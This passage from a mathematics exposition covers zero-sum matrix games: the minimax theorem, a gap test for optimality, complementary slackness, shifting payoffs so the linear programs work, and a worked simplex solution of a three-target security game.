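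Another proof, due to Loomis, uses neither the lemma nor linear programming. It is von Stengel's favourite and works by induction on the size of the table. Let $v$ be the lowest ceiling and $u$ the highest floor, reached by $y$ and $w$. If the expected loss is exactly $v$ for every column against $y$ and exactly $u$ for every row against $w$, then $y'Aw$ equals both numbers and $u = v$. Otherwise, some column gives less than $v$ or some row gives more than $u$. Suppose column $j$ gives less than $v$. Deleting it leaves a smaller game, which by induction has a value $\bar v$, and $\bar v \le u$ because the attacker has lost an option. If $\bar v$ were less than $v$, the defender could mix a little of the smaller game's optimal strategy into $y$. This would bring every remaining column below $v$, and a small enough change would keep column $j$ below $v$ too. But $v$ is the lowest ceiling, so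 $v \le \bar v$. Hence $v \le \bar v \le u \le v$, and all of them are equal. If instead a row gives more than $u$, the same argument works with the players exchanged.

### The gap test

Suppose that a solver, a colleague or a lucky guess supplies a pair of strategies. To check them, first make sure that each is a list of non-negative numbers summing to one. Then compute

$$\text{gap} \;=\; \max_j\,(A'y)_j \;-\; \min_i\,(Aw)_i .$$

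The gap for a pair of strategies is the defender's security level minus the attacker's, and by weak duality it cannot be negative. If the gap is zero, the two levels are equal and both strategies are optimal. The attacker's strategy guarantees an expected payoff of at least this common level, so no defender strategy can have a lower security level. The defender's strategy keeps the expected payoff at or below the common level, so no attacker strategy can have a higher one. Conversely, by the minimax theorem, every optimal pair has a gap of zero.

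The check needs only the table and the two strategies, not the solver's reported value or how the solver found them. If the gap is zero, the one-line proof of weak duality is enough to show that both strategies are optimal. Strong duality guarantees that a pair with zero gap exists.

*The Minimax Theorem* (Daskalakis, 2017) illustrates the test with an election. Two candidates each choose a campaign theme, and the table shows how many million voters the defender loses to the attacker.

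| | Economy | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 3 | −2 |
| Tax cuts | −1 | 1 |

The proposed strategies are $y = (\tfrac27, \tfrac57)$ for the defender and $w = (\tfrac37, \tfrac47)$ for the attacker. The defender's expected loss is $\tfrac17$ against either column when playing $y$, and $\tfrac17$ with either row when the attacker plays $w$. The gap between the two losses is zero, so the strategies are optimal and the value is $\tfrac17$.

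If a solver rounded the same strategies to two decimals, giving (0.29, 0.71) and (0.43, 0.57), the expected losses would be 0.16 and 0.13 for the columns and 0.15 and 0.14 for the rows. The gap between the two guarantees would be $0.16 - 0.14 = 0.02$. The value lies between 0.14 and 0.16, so neither guarantee can be more than 0.02 worse than the best possible, which is good enough for most purposes.

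A large gap does not show which player's strategy is suboptimal. For example, if the attacker tosses a fair coin instead, the floor drops to 0 and the gap is $\tfrac17$, even though the defender's strategy is still optimal.

Two strategies need not both be optimal when their expected loss $y'Aw$ equals the value. In the game with rows (1, 4) and (3, 2), always playing column 1 against the optimal defender gives an expected loss of $\tfrac52$, which is the value. But column 1 guarantees the attacker a loss of only 1 for the defender, so the gap is $\tfrac52 - 1 = \tfrac32$.

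### Any optimal strategy can meet any other

Any optimal $y$ has zero gap with any optimal $w$, so the players do not need to agree on a matching pair even when a game has many optimal strategies. Daskalakis calls this corollary "Anything Goes". It holds because the first term of the gap depends only on $y$ and equals $V$ for every optimal $y$, while the second term depends only on $w$ and equals $V$ for every optimal $w$.

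A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone, exactly when its gap is zero. If the gap is zero, the pair's expected loss equals both guarantees, so neither player can do better by switching. Conversely, suppose a pair is an equilibrium with expected loss $z$. No column gives an expected loss above $z$ against $y$, and no row gives one below $z$ against $w$, so the gap is at most $z - z = 0$. The equilibria of a zero-sum game are therefore exactly the optimal pairs.

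Outside zero-sum games, equilibria may not combine like this. Daskalakis gives the familiar example of two friends who want to spend the afternoon together, one preferring football and the other the theatre. Both going to football is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the theatre. If each friend follows a different equilibrium, they end up apart and neither gets anything.

Security games are a partial exception. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) study a defender who covers targets and an attacker who strikes one, without assuming that one side's loss is the other's gain. They prove that the equilibria are still interchangeable. But limiting the attacker's gain and limiting the defender's own loss, which are the same aim in a zero-sum game, can now require different strategies. In their example, one guard covers three targets that are equally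 attractive to the attacker, but the defender benefits more from catching the attacker at some targets than at others. The defender must cover each target with probability $\tfrac13$ to minimize the attacker's best gain, but with probabilities $\tfrac6{11}$, $\tfrac3{11}$ and $\tfrac2{11}$ to get the best guarantee for itself.

### Which actions the players use

For an optimal pair, $y'Aw = V$. Since the entries of $y$ sum to one, and so do those of $w$, this can be written in two ways:

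$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\bigl((Aw)_i - V\bigr) = 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\bigl(V - (A'y)_j\bigr) = 0 .$$

No factor in either sum is negative, so every product must be zero. The defender therefore plays only rows whose expected loss against $w$ is exactly $V$, and the attacker plays only columns whose expected yield against $y$ is exactly $V$. A row that loses more than $V$ or a column that yields less has slack, and neither player uses an action with slack. This property is called complementary slackness. It holds for every pair of optimal strategies, so an action with slack against even one of the opponent's optimal strategies has probability zero in every optimal strategy of the player who chooses it.

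Crawford applies this to Morra. Each player simultaneously shows one or two fingers and calls a total, and a player who calls the total correctly wins that amount from the other. The game is symmetric, so its value is zero. One optimal strategy is always to call three, showing one finger with probability $\rho$ and two fingers otherwise, for any $\rho$ from $\tfrac47$ to $\tfrac35$. Against this strategy, an opponent who shows one finger and calls two gains $5\rho - 3$ on average, and an opponent who shows two and calls four gains $4 - 7\rho$. Both gains are negative when $\rho$ is strictly inside the interval, so no optimal strategy uses either action. Showing one and calling two wins 2 from an opponent who shows one and calls three, but it loses 3 to an opponent who shows two and calls three, which happens often enough under such a mixture to make the average gain negative.

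The converse of complementary slackness fails, because an action can yield exactly $V$ and still go unused. One of von Stengel's examples, with the defender on the rows, has the rows (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the value 1. The attacker's optimal strategy plays each column with probability 1/2, so the defender's expected loss is 1 in every row. Always playing the first row is optimal for the defender and leaves the other two unused, but playing each row a third of the time is also optimal. The equalizer theorem in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* shows more generally that if an action yields exactly $V$ against every optimal strategy of the opponent, then some optimal strategy uses it.

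In a target game, complementary slackness means that the optimal defender gives every target that the attacker might strike the same expected loss, $V$. Some targets may not be worth striking. In the three-target game, the defender loses only 1 from a strike on target 3, even when it is unguarded. This is less than the game's value of $\tfrac75$, so the optimal attacker never strikes target 3. The optimal defender never guards it either, because a guard there leaves a loss of 5 or 3 from strikes on the other two targets.

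The attacker's probabilities, in turn, must make the defender's useful guard positions equally good, and this has a surprising consequence. Suppose there are two targets, with losses $L_1 > L_2 > -1$ when unprotected and −1 when protected. The two guard positions cost the same when

$$-w_1 + L_2 w_2 = L_1 w_1 - w_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{1 + L_2}{1 + L_1} .$$

This ratio is less than 1, so the attacker strikes the more valuable target less often. The defender's probabilities are in the inverse ratio, so the defender protects that target more often.

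## Making the payoffs positive, and what happens otherwise

The derivation of the standard programs assumed that every entry of the loss matrix is positive. It needed this for the division by the guarantee $v$, because dividing an inequality by a number keeps its direction only if the number is positive. Many tables have zeros or negative entries. For example, if a defender's own gains are (4, 1) in the first row and (2, 3) in the second, the loss matrix is

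| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −4 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −2 | −3 |

A defender who tosses a fair coin here has expected losses of −3 and −2, so the security level $v$ is −2. Dividing $-3 \le -2$ by −2 reverses the inequality and gives $\tfrac32 \ge 1$, but the standard program requires a value of at most 1. The normalised strategy $y/v$ would also have negative entries, which the program does not allow. If the security level were zero, we could not divide by it.

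The usual remedy is to add a constant to every entry in the table. Adding 5 here gives the rows (1, 4) and (3, 2), a game solved above.

### Adding a constant to every entry

Let $k$ be the constant, called the shift. The shifted table is $A + k\mathbf 1\mathbf 1'$, where $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1'$ is an $m$ by $n$ table of ones. For any two mixed strategies,

$$y'(A + k\mathbf 1\mathbf 1')w = y'Aw + k\,(y'\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1'w) = y'Aw + k ,$$

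because the entries of $y$ sum to one and so do those of $w$. Von Stengel proves the rule with this one line. In words, the loss is $k$ higher wherever the row and column meet, so the average loss is $k$ higher too.

Every security level therefore rises by exactly $k$ for both players. The strategies with the lowest ceiling and the highest floor remain optimal, and the value changes from $V$ to $V + k$. In the example, the optimal strategies are those of the game with rows (1, 4) and (3, 2), namely $y = (\tfrac14, \tfrac34)$ and $w = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The value is $\tfrac52 - 5 = -\tfrac52$, so the defender can secure an average gain of $\tfrac52$.

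Adding $k$ does change the normalised strategies. We recover the probabilities by multiplying these strategies by the shifted game's value, here $\tfrac52$, and only then subtract $k$ from that value to get the original game's value, $-\tfrac52$. Multiplying by $-\tfrac52$ instead would give negative probabilities.

Multiplying every entry by a positive constant $t$ also leaves the optimal strategies unchanged. Each expected loss becomes $t$ times as large, so the value becomes $tV$. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) list this rule next to the one for shifts in *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers*. Scaling lets us change the currency or clear fractions from a table, but it cannot replace the shift, because $tV$ has the same sign as $V$. A negative multiplier would turn losses into gains and so swap the players' aims.

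Other changes to the payoffs can change the optimal strategies, even if they keep the entries in the same order. Squaring the entries of the game with rows (1, 4) and (3, 2) gives (1, 16) and (9, 4), and the attacker's optimal strategy moves from $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ to $(\tfrac35, \tfrac25)$. Tewolde (2021) studies transformations that act on each player's payoffs separately, strategy by strategy, in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*. Only positive affine transformations, which multiply by a positive number and add a constant, preserve the equilibria of every game.

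### The exact condition

The standard programs work if all the entries are positive, but they also work with zero or negative entries as long as $V$ is positive. Every strategy of the defender has a ceiling of at least $V$, so when $V$ is positive, the defender can divide by any ceiling. The attacker also has at least one strategy with a positive floor, because an optimal strategy has floor $V$.

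Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani (2024), in *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem*, prove that the sign of the value decides the matter completely. With the defender on the rows, their result is:

- if $V > 0$, both standard programs have the optimal sum $1/V$;
- if $V \le 0$, the defender's program is unbounded and the attacker's is infeasible.

Suppose first that $V > 0$, and let $y$ and $w$ be optimal strategies, so that $A'y \le V\mathbf 1$ and $Aw \ge V\mathbf 1$. Dividing by $V$ shows that $y/V$ is feasible for the defender's program and $w/V$ for the attacker's. The entries of each sum to $1/V$. Weak duality holds for the standard programs whatever the signs of the entries of $A$, so no feasible point of the defender's program has a larger sum, no feasible point of the attacker's has a smaller one, and both points are optimal. Multiplying any optimal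 $\tilde y$ or $\tilde w$ by $V$ then recovers an optimal strategy, as before.

Now suppose that $V \le 0$. The defender's optimal strategy satisfies $A'y \le V\mathbf 1 \le 0$. Multiplying it by any $t \ge 0$ gives

$$A'(ty) \le 0 \le \mathbf 1, \qquad \mathbf 1'(ty) = t ,$$

so $ty$ is feasible however large $t$ is, and the sum has no maximum. The attacker's program has no feasible point at all, because any such point would correspond, as before, to a mixed strategy with a positive floor, contradicting $V \le 0$.

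Every game falls under exactly one of these two cases, so the converses also hold. If the defender's program has a finite optimal sum, the game's value is positive and equals the reciprocal of that sum. If the program is unbounded, the game's value is zero or negative.

The same two cases appear in matrix theory without any mention of games. *Invertible linear preservers of semipositive matrices* (Mer, 2026) uses a theorem of the alternative, which states that for any matrix $A$ there is either a non-zero $w \ge 0$ with every entry of $Aw$ positive or a non-zero $y \ge 0$ with no entry of $A'y$ positive, but not both. When scaled to sum to one, $w$ is an attacker's strategy that guarantees a positive loss, and $y$ is a defender's strategy that guarantees a loss of at most zero. They cannot both exist because $y'Aw$ would then be both positive and not positive. To prove that a value is positive,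 it is therefore enough to find one attacker's strategy that guarantees a positive loss, even if it is not optimal.

An unbounded program does not solve the game. In the table of negative losses above, the defender's inequalities are

$$-4\tilde y_1 - 2\tilde y_2 \le 1, \qquad -\tilde y_1 - 3\tilde y_2 \le 1 ,$$

and every pair of non-negative weights satisfies them. A solver might report that the sum grows without limit along the direction (1, 0), which corresponds to always playing row 1. That strategy has security level −1, much worse for the defender than the optimal $-\tfrac52$. As Adler and colleagues point out, any strategy that holds the loss to zero or below proves that the program is unbounded, whether or not it is optimal.

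If we knew the value was negative, we could divide by $-v$ instead. The defender would then minimise the sum of the weights subject to $-A'\tilde y \ge \mathbf 1$, and the attacker would maximise the sum subject to $-A\tilde w \le \mathbf 1$. In the example this gives the defender $(\tfrac1{10}, \tfrac3{10})$ again. But neither version works when the value is zero.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, each player lays down a coin, heads or tails. The attacker wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so the loss matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A defender who plays each row half the time has an expected loss of 0 against either column, and an attacker who plays each column half the time has an expected gain of 0 against either row, so $V = 0$.

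The defender's standard program is to maximise $\tilde y_1 + \tilde y_2$ subject to

$$\tilde y_1 - \tilde y_2 \le 1, \qquad -\tilde y_1 + \tilde y_2 \le 1, \qquad \tilde y_1, \tilde y_2 \ge 0 .$$

The point $\tilde y = (t, t)$ makes both left sides zero, so it is feasible for every $t \ge 0$, and its sum $2t$ can be as large as we like. Equal weights on the two rows cancel in both columns, and the running totals never approach the limit of 1. The attacker's program requires

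$$\tilde w_1 - \tilde w_2 \ge 1, \qquad -\tilde w_1 + \tilde w_2 \ge 1 ,$$

and adding these gives $0 \ge 2$, so no weights satisfy both.

Shifting the table by any positive amount repairs both programs, even if some entries remain negative:

| Shift $k$ | Smallest entry | Optimal $\tilde y$ | Optimal sum | Shifted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ | $\tfrac12$ | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | 1 | 1 |
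| $\tfrac12$ | $-\tfrac12$ | (1, 1) | 2 | $\tfrac12$ |
| $\tfrac1{10}$ | $-\tfrac9{10}$ | (5, 5) | 10 | $\tfrac1{10}$ |
| 0 | −1 | none | unbounded | 0 |

In each of the first four rows, scaling $\tilde y$ to sum to one gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and subtracting $k$ from the shifted game's value gives 0. The optimal sum grows without limit as $k$ approaches zero.

The constant must be added to every entry, including the positive ones. Adding 2 only to the two negative entries would turn matching pennies into a table of ones. Every strategy would then be optimal, including always playing heads, which in the original game loses 1 to an attacker who also plays heads.

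*Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* includes a proof that every symmetric game has value zero, as matching pennies does. In a symmetric game, such as Morra or rock-paper-scissors, exchanging the players leaves the game unchanged, so $A = -A'$. If one player copies the other's mixed strategy $y$, the expected loss is $y'Ay$. This equals $y'A'y$, because transposing a single number does not change it, and $y'A'y = -y'Ay$, so the expected loss is zero. By copying, the attacker can keep any ceiling from being negative, and the defender can keep any floor from being positive. The unshifted programs therefore fail for every symmetric game.

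### Reading the sign off the table

The three-target game has the rows (−1, 3, 1), (5, −1, 1) and (5, 3, −1). Its unshifted programs work despite the three negative entries because the game's value is positive. If the attacker strikes each target a third of the time, the expected loss in each row is a third of the row's sum. The sums are 3, 5 and 7, so the attacker is guaranteed at least 1. The value is $\tfrac75$, so both unshifted programs have the optimal sum $\tfrac57$.

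By this argument, the value of any table is positive if every row has a positive sum. The value is also positive if some column has only positive entries, because the attacker can always play that column. The value is at most zero if some row has no positive entry. It is also at most zero if no column has a positive sum, because the defender can play every row equally often.

If a table has no negative entries, its value is positive exactly when every row has at least one positive entry. If every row has one, every row sum is positive, so the value is positive by the row-sum test. If some row is all zeros, the defender can play it and lose nothing. Diakonikolas and Kornowski (2026), in *Nearly-Tight Oracle Complexity of Packing and Covering Linear Programs*, exclude tables with an all-zero row for this reason. They also remove all-zero columns, but these cause no problem for the programs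 because the attacker can leave them unused.

Harvard University's *Lesson24 Game Theory and LP handout* assumes that the entries are at least zero, concludes that $v \ge 0$, and then divides by $v$, which could be zero. The theorem that follows is correct because it requires positive entries, but the derivation does not cover matrices with an all-zero row. For example, if the rows are (0, 0) and (1, 2), the first row is a defence that stops every attack at no cost. The defender's inequalities are $\tilde y_2 \le 1$ and $2\tilde y_2 \le 1$. Neither limits $\tilde y_1$, so the program is unbounded.

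### Choosing the shift

These tests do not always give an answer. The two-target game from the end of the previous section, with losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ from unprotected strikes, has the value

$$V = \frac{L_1L_2 - 1}{L_1 + L_2 + 2} .$$

With $L_2 = \tfrac14$, the unshifted programs work when $L_1 = 5$, where the value is $\tfrac1{29}$, but fail when $L_1 = 3$, where it is $-\tfrac1{21}$. The first row is $(-1, \tfrac14)$ in both games, so its sum is negative and the row-sum test cannot prove that the value is positive in either. For larger tables there is usually no such formula, and finding the sign of the value can be as much work as solving the game.

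It is therefore simpler to shift first. Since the shifted game has value $V + k$, the programs work exactly when $k > -V$. Adler and colleagues accordingly interpret a value of zero or below as a measure of how far the attacker's program is from being feasible. The number $-V$ is unknown in advance, but $V$ is at least as large as the smallest entry of the table, so it is always safe to choose

$$k > -\min_{i,j} a_{ij} .$$

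Every shifted entry is then positive, and so is the shifted value. Wei gives this rule, which requires only one pass through the table to find the smallest entry and one addition per entry. In the three-target game the smallest entry is −1, so any $k$ above 1 satisfies the rule. If every entry is already positive, $k = 0$ is enough.

When the entries are whole numbers, a convenient constant to add to each is one minus the smallest entry, which makes the smallest shifted entry 1. The value of the shifted game is then at least 1, so the optimal sum is at most 1.

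If the attacker has a strategy known to guarantee at least $u$, any $k > -u$ also works, because $V \ge u$. This can allow a much smaller shift, but there is little reason to make $k$ as small as possible. Asadi and Chatterjee note that the value changes by no more than the largest change in any entry. If the shifted value is 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the entries could therefore reduce it to zero and make a program with an optimal sum of 100 unbounded. An enormous shift is also unwise, because rounding can then obscure the differences between entries.

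## Solving the three-target game by hand

The smallest entry in the three-target table is −1, so adding $k = 2$ to every entry makes them all positive and guarantees that both standard programs have solutions. The shifted table is

| | Strike 1 | Strike 2 | Strike 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Protect 2 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Protect 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The defender's program has one inequality for each column:

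$$\text{maximise } \tilde y_1+\tilde y_2+\tilde y_3 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{aligned} \tilde y_1 + 7\tilde y_2 + 7\tilde y_3 &\le 1,\\ 5\tilde y_1 + \tilde y_2 + 5\tilde y_3 &\le 1,\\ 3\tilde y_1 + 3\tilde y_2 + \tilde y_3 &\le 1,\end{aligned}\qquad \tilde y \ge 0 .$$

The attacker's program has one for each row:

$$\text{minimise } \tilde w_1+\tilde w_2+\tilde w_3 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{aligned} \tilde w_1 + 5\tilde w_2 + 3\tilde w_3 &\ge 1,\\ 7\tilde w_1 + \tilde w_2 + 3\tilde w_3 &\ge 1,\\ 7\tilde w_1 + 5\tilde w_2 + \tilde w_3 &\ge 1,\end{aligned}\qquad \tilde w \ge 0 .$$

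We only have to solve the defender's program, because the simplex method gives the attacker's solution along with it.

### The simplex method

Dantzig developed the simplex method in 1947, with help from the economists Leonid Hurwicz and Tjalling Koopmans. In *The Simplex Method*, Border (2020) notes that faster methods now exist but that this one is easy to understand and gives exact answers if we calculate in fractions.

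The defender's feasible points form a solid with flat faces. Because the objective is linear, at least one corner of the solid is optimal. The simplex method starts at a corner and moves along edges to neighbouring corners, increasing the objective where it can, until no neighbour is better.

To find the corners by algebra, we turn each inequality into an equation by adding a variable for its slack:

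$$\begin{aligned} \tilde y_1 + 7\tilde y_2 + 7\tilde y_3 + s_1 &= 1,\\ 5\tilde y_1 + \tilde y_2 + 5\tilde y_3 + s_2 &= 1,\\ 3\tilde y_1 + 3\tilde y_2 + \tilde y_3 + s_3 &= 1. \end{aligned}$$

We now have three equations in six unknowns. Suppose we set three of the unknowns to zero and solve for the other three. If there is exactly one solution and it has no negative values, that solution is a corner. The three unknowns we solve for form the basis.

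The easiest corner to start from has $\tilde y = 0$ and every slack equal to 1. It is feasible because the right-hand sides are positive. In the attacker's program, $\tilde w = 0$ violates all three inequalities, so we would first need a separate calculation to find a feasible point.

A tableau records the equations, with one row for each variable in the basis:

| Basis | $\tilde y_1$ | $\tilde y_2$ | $\tilde y_3$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | Right side | Ratio |
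|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $s_2$ | **5** | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $\tfrac15$ |
| $s_3$ | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $\tfrac13$ |
| Objective | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The objective row stands for the equation $z - \tilde y_1 - \tilde y_2 - \tilde y_3 = 0$, where $z$ is the sum we want to maximise. A negative entry means that increasing that column's variable from zero would increase $z$. Each step of the method, called a pivot, swaps one variable into the basis and another out:

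1. Choose a column with a negative entry in the objective row. Its variable enters the basis.
2. In each row with a positive entry in that column, divide the right side by the entry. The variable of the row with the smallest ratio leaves the basis, because it is the first to reach zero as the entering variable grows.
3. Divide the leaving variable's row by its entry in the chosen column. Then add multiples of it to the other rows, including the objective row, to make every other entry in that column zero.

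The method stops at an optimum when the objective row has no negative entries. If a column has a negative entry in the objective row but no positive entry above it, the program is unbounded. Such a column appears after one pivot in the unshifted program for matching pennies.

### Two pivots

All three columns are eligible at the start, and we choose $\tilde y_1$. The smallest ratio is $\tfrac15$, in the row for $s_2$, so $s_2$ leaves. We divide its row by 5, subtract the result once from the first row and three times from the third, and add it once to the objective row:

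| Basis | $\tilde y_1$ | $\tilde y_2$ | $\tilde y_3$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | Right side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0 | **34/5** | 6 | 1 | −1/5 | 0 | 4/5 | $\tfrac2{17}$ |
| $\tilde y_1$ | 1 | 1/5 | 1 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 1 |
| $s_3$ | 0 | 12/5 | −2 | 0 | −3/5 | 1 | 2/5 | $\tfrac16$ |
| Objective | 0 | −4/5 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 1/5 | |

The new corner is $\tilde y = (\tfrac15, 0, 0)$, which corresponds to always protecting target 1. Its entries sum to $\tfrac15$. The reciprocal is 5, and subtracting the shift gives 3, the security level of that pure strategy.

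The only negative entry in the objective row is now under $\tilde y_2$, so $\tilde y_2$ enters. The smallest ratio is $\tfrac2{17}$, so $s_1$ leaves. The second pivot gives

| Basis | $\tilde y_1$ | $\tilde y_2$ | $\tilde y_3$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tilde y_2$ | 0 | 1 | 15/17 | 5/34 | −1/34 | 0 | 2/17 |
| $\tilde y_1$ | 1 | 0 | 14/17 | −1/34 | 7/34 | 0 | 3/17 |
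| $s_3$ | 0 | 0 | −70/17 | −6/17 | −9/17 | 1 | 2/17 |
| Objective | 0 | 0 | 12/17 | 2/17 | 3/17 | 0 | 5/17 |

No entry in the objective row is negative, so this corner is optimal. When reading the right-hand column, we have to use the labels on the left, because the basis is in no particular order. Here the first row gives $\tilde y_2$ and the second gives $\tilde y_1$. Since $\tilde y_3$ is not in the basis, it is zero, and the solution is

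$$\tilde y = \left(\tfrac3{17}, \tfrac2{17}, 0\right), \qquad \mathbf 1'\tilde y = \tfrac5{17}.$$

The value of the shifted game is therefore $\tfrac{17}5$. Multiplying $\tilde y$ by this value gives $y = (\tfrac35, \tfrac25, 0)$, and subtracting the shift gives the original game's value, $V = \tfrac{17}5 - 2 = \tfrac75$.

The choice of the first column affects the number of pivots but not the result. If $\tilde y_3$ enters first, three pivots raise the sum from 0 to $\tfrac17$, then to $\tfrac15$ and finally to $\tfrac5{17}$, and the last pivot removes $\tilde y_3$ from the basis again. Border quotes Dantzig's experience that a program rarely takes more pivots than three times its number of constraints, although Klee and Minty constructed programs for which the number of pivots grows exponentially.

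When two rows tie for the smallest ratio, the pivot leaves a zero on the right side, and a later pivot may then change the basis without increasing the sum. In one of Border's examples, six such pivots lead back to the first tableau. He gives a tie-breaking rule that prevents this, which the three-target game does not need because it has no ties.

Dividing by $v$ also saves work here. The textbook chapter *Zero-Sum Games* keeps the value as a variable when it solves a version of rock-paper-scissors, so its tableau needs an extra column for the value and an extra row for the equation that makes the probabilities sum to one. The other right-hand sides start at zero. As a result, the first ratio test is a three-way tie, and none of the three pivots changes the objective.

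### The attacker's solution in the objective row

The final objective row has the entries $\tfrac2{17}$, $\tfrac3{17}$ and 0 under the three slack variables. These are the attacker's normalised strategy:

$$\tilde w = \left(\tfrac2{17}, \tfrac3{17}, 0\right), \qquad w = \tfrac{17}5\,\tilde w = \left(\tfrac25, \tfrac35, 0\right).$$

To see why, follow what the pivots do to the objective row. They only ever add multiples of the three constraint rows to it. Let $\tilde w_j$ be the total multiple of the original constraint for column $j$ that they have added so far. The column for $s_j$ began with a 1 in that constraint's row and zeros everywhere else, so its entry in the objective row is now $\tilde w_j$ itself. The column for $\tilde y_i$ began with −1 in the objective row and the shifted losses for row $i$ above it, so its entry is now

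$$(\text{shifted loss in row } i \text{ against } \tilde w) - 1 ,$$

which is the slack in the attacker's inequality for row $i$. The right side has grown from 0 to $\mathbf 1'\tilde w$, because each constraint has a 1 there.

Therefore, since no entry is negative, $\tilde w$ is nonnegative and satisfies all the attacker's inequalities. The entry on the right is also the defender's sum, so the two programs have feasible points with equal sums, and by weak duality both points are optimal.

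After the first pivot, the entries under the slacks were $(0, \tfrac15, 0)$, which corresponds to always striking target 2. This guarantees the attacker little, because the defender can protect that target. The second row's total is $\tfrac15$, which is $\tfrac45$ short of the required 1, so the entry under $\tilde y_2$ was $-\tfrac45$. The second pivot removed this shortfall.

### Checking the answer

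The check should use the original losses, so that it also catches mistakes in the shift. Both strategies are non-negative and sum to one. The six constraints are

| Action | Expected loss | Required | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike 1 | $-1\cdot\tfrac35 + 5\cdot\tfrac25 = \tfrac75$ | at most $\tfrac75$ | 0 |
| Strike 2 | $3\cdot\tfrac35 - 1\cdot\tfrac25 = \tfrac75$ | at most $\tfrac75$ | 0 |
| Strike 3 | $1\cdot\tfrac35 + 1\cdot\tfrac25 = 1$ | at most $\tfrac75$ | $\tfrac25$ |
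| Protect 1 | $-1\cdot\tfrac25 + 3\cdot\tfrac35 = \tfrac75$ | at least $\tfrac75$ | 0 |
| Protect 2 | $5\cdot\tfrac25 - 1\cdot\tfrac35 = \tfrac75$ | at least $\tfrac75$ | 0 |
| Protect 3 | $5\cdot\tfrac25 + 3\cdot\tfrac35 = \tfrac{19}5$ | at least $\tfrac75$ | $\tfrac{12}5$ |

The first three lines use the defender's strategy and the last three use the attacker's. The defender's largest expected loss and the attacker's smallest expected gain are both $\tfrac75$, so the gap is zero.

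### What the solution means

Randomising lowers the defender's guaranteed maximum from 3 to $\tfrac75$ and raises the attacker's guaranteed minimum from −1 to $\tfrac75$. The defender protects target 1 with probability $\tfrac35$ and target 2 with probability $\tfrac25$. The attacker reverses these probabilities, as in the two-target game.

Neither player uses target 3, because even an unprotected strike there yields only 1, which is less than the value of the game. It doesn't matter how well a guard would work there, because the same strategies would still pass all six checks if the payoff of −1 for a protected strike at target 3 were any other number.

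The attacker has a reason to strike target 3 only if the loss from an unprotected strike there is above $\tfrac75$. If that loss were 2, the defender's best strategy would be $(\tfrac59, \tfrac13, \tfrac19)$, the attacker's would be $(\tfrac29, \tfrac13, \tfrac49)$, and the value of the game would rise to $\tfrac53$. A defender who leaves a target unguarded therefore needs to be confident that the loss from an unprotected strike there is below the value of the game.

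### The Shapley–Snow theorem

In 1950, Lloyd Shapley and R. N. Snow published a theorem that gives a second way to calculate the solution, from a square block of the table. A pair of optimal strategies is basic if neither strategy is a mixture of two other optimal strategies. Every matrix game has at least one basic pair. Shapley (1951), in *On Determining the Full Set of Solutions of a Finite Game*, restates the theorem for games whose value is not zero: a pair of optimal strategies is basic exactly when some rows and an equal number of columns form an invertible matrix $B$ with

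$$V = \frac{1}{\mathbf 1'B^{-1}\mathbf 1}, \qquad y_B' = V\,\mathbf 1'B^{-1}, \qquad w_B = V\,B^{-1}\mathbf 1 .$$

Here $y_B$ and $w_B$ are the probabilities of the rows and columns in $B$. All other actions have probability zero.

The formulas come from treating the inequalities for the actions in $B$ as equations. If every row in $B$ gives the defender the same expected loss, the attacker's normalised strategy satisfies $B\tilde w = \mathbf 1$, so $\tilde w = B^{-1}\mathbf 1$. The entries of $\tilde w$ sum to $\mathbf 1'B^{-1}\mathbf 1$, the sum of all the entries of $B^{-1}$, which equals $1/V$. Solving $B'\tilde y = \mathbf 1$ in the same way gives the defender's formula.

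In the shifted three-target game, both players use only their first two actions, so we take

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 7 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^{-1} = \frac{1}{34}\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 5 \\ 7 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of the inverse sum to $\tfrac{10}{34} = \tfrac5{17}$, so the shifted value is $\tfrac{17}5$, as before. The column sums, $\tfrac6{34}$ and $\tfrac4{34}$, are the defender's normalised weights $\tfrac3{17}$ and $\tfrac2{17}$. The row sums are the attacker's weights, $\tfrac2{17}$ and $\tfrac3{17}$.

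The final tableau already contains the transpose of this inverse. The entries under $s_1$ and $s_2$ are $(-\tfrac1{34}, \tfrac7{34})$ in the row for $\tilde y_1$ and $(\tfrac5{34}, -\tfrac1{34})$ in the row for $\tilde y_2$. Border explains that pivoting inverts the matrix of the basis columns and leaves the result under the slack variables. We can therefore view the simplex method as a search for a suitable $B$.

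Another version of the theorem needs no shift, even if the value is zero. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Patience of Matrix Games*, state it with the adjugate of $B$, which equals $\det(B)\,B^{-1}$ when the inverse exists:

$$V = \frac{\det(B)}{\mathbf 1'\operatorname{adj}(B)\,\mathbf 1} .$$

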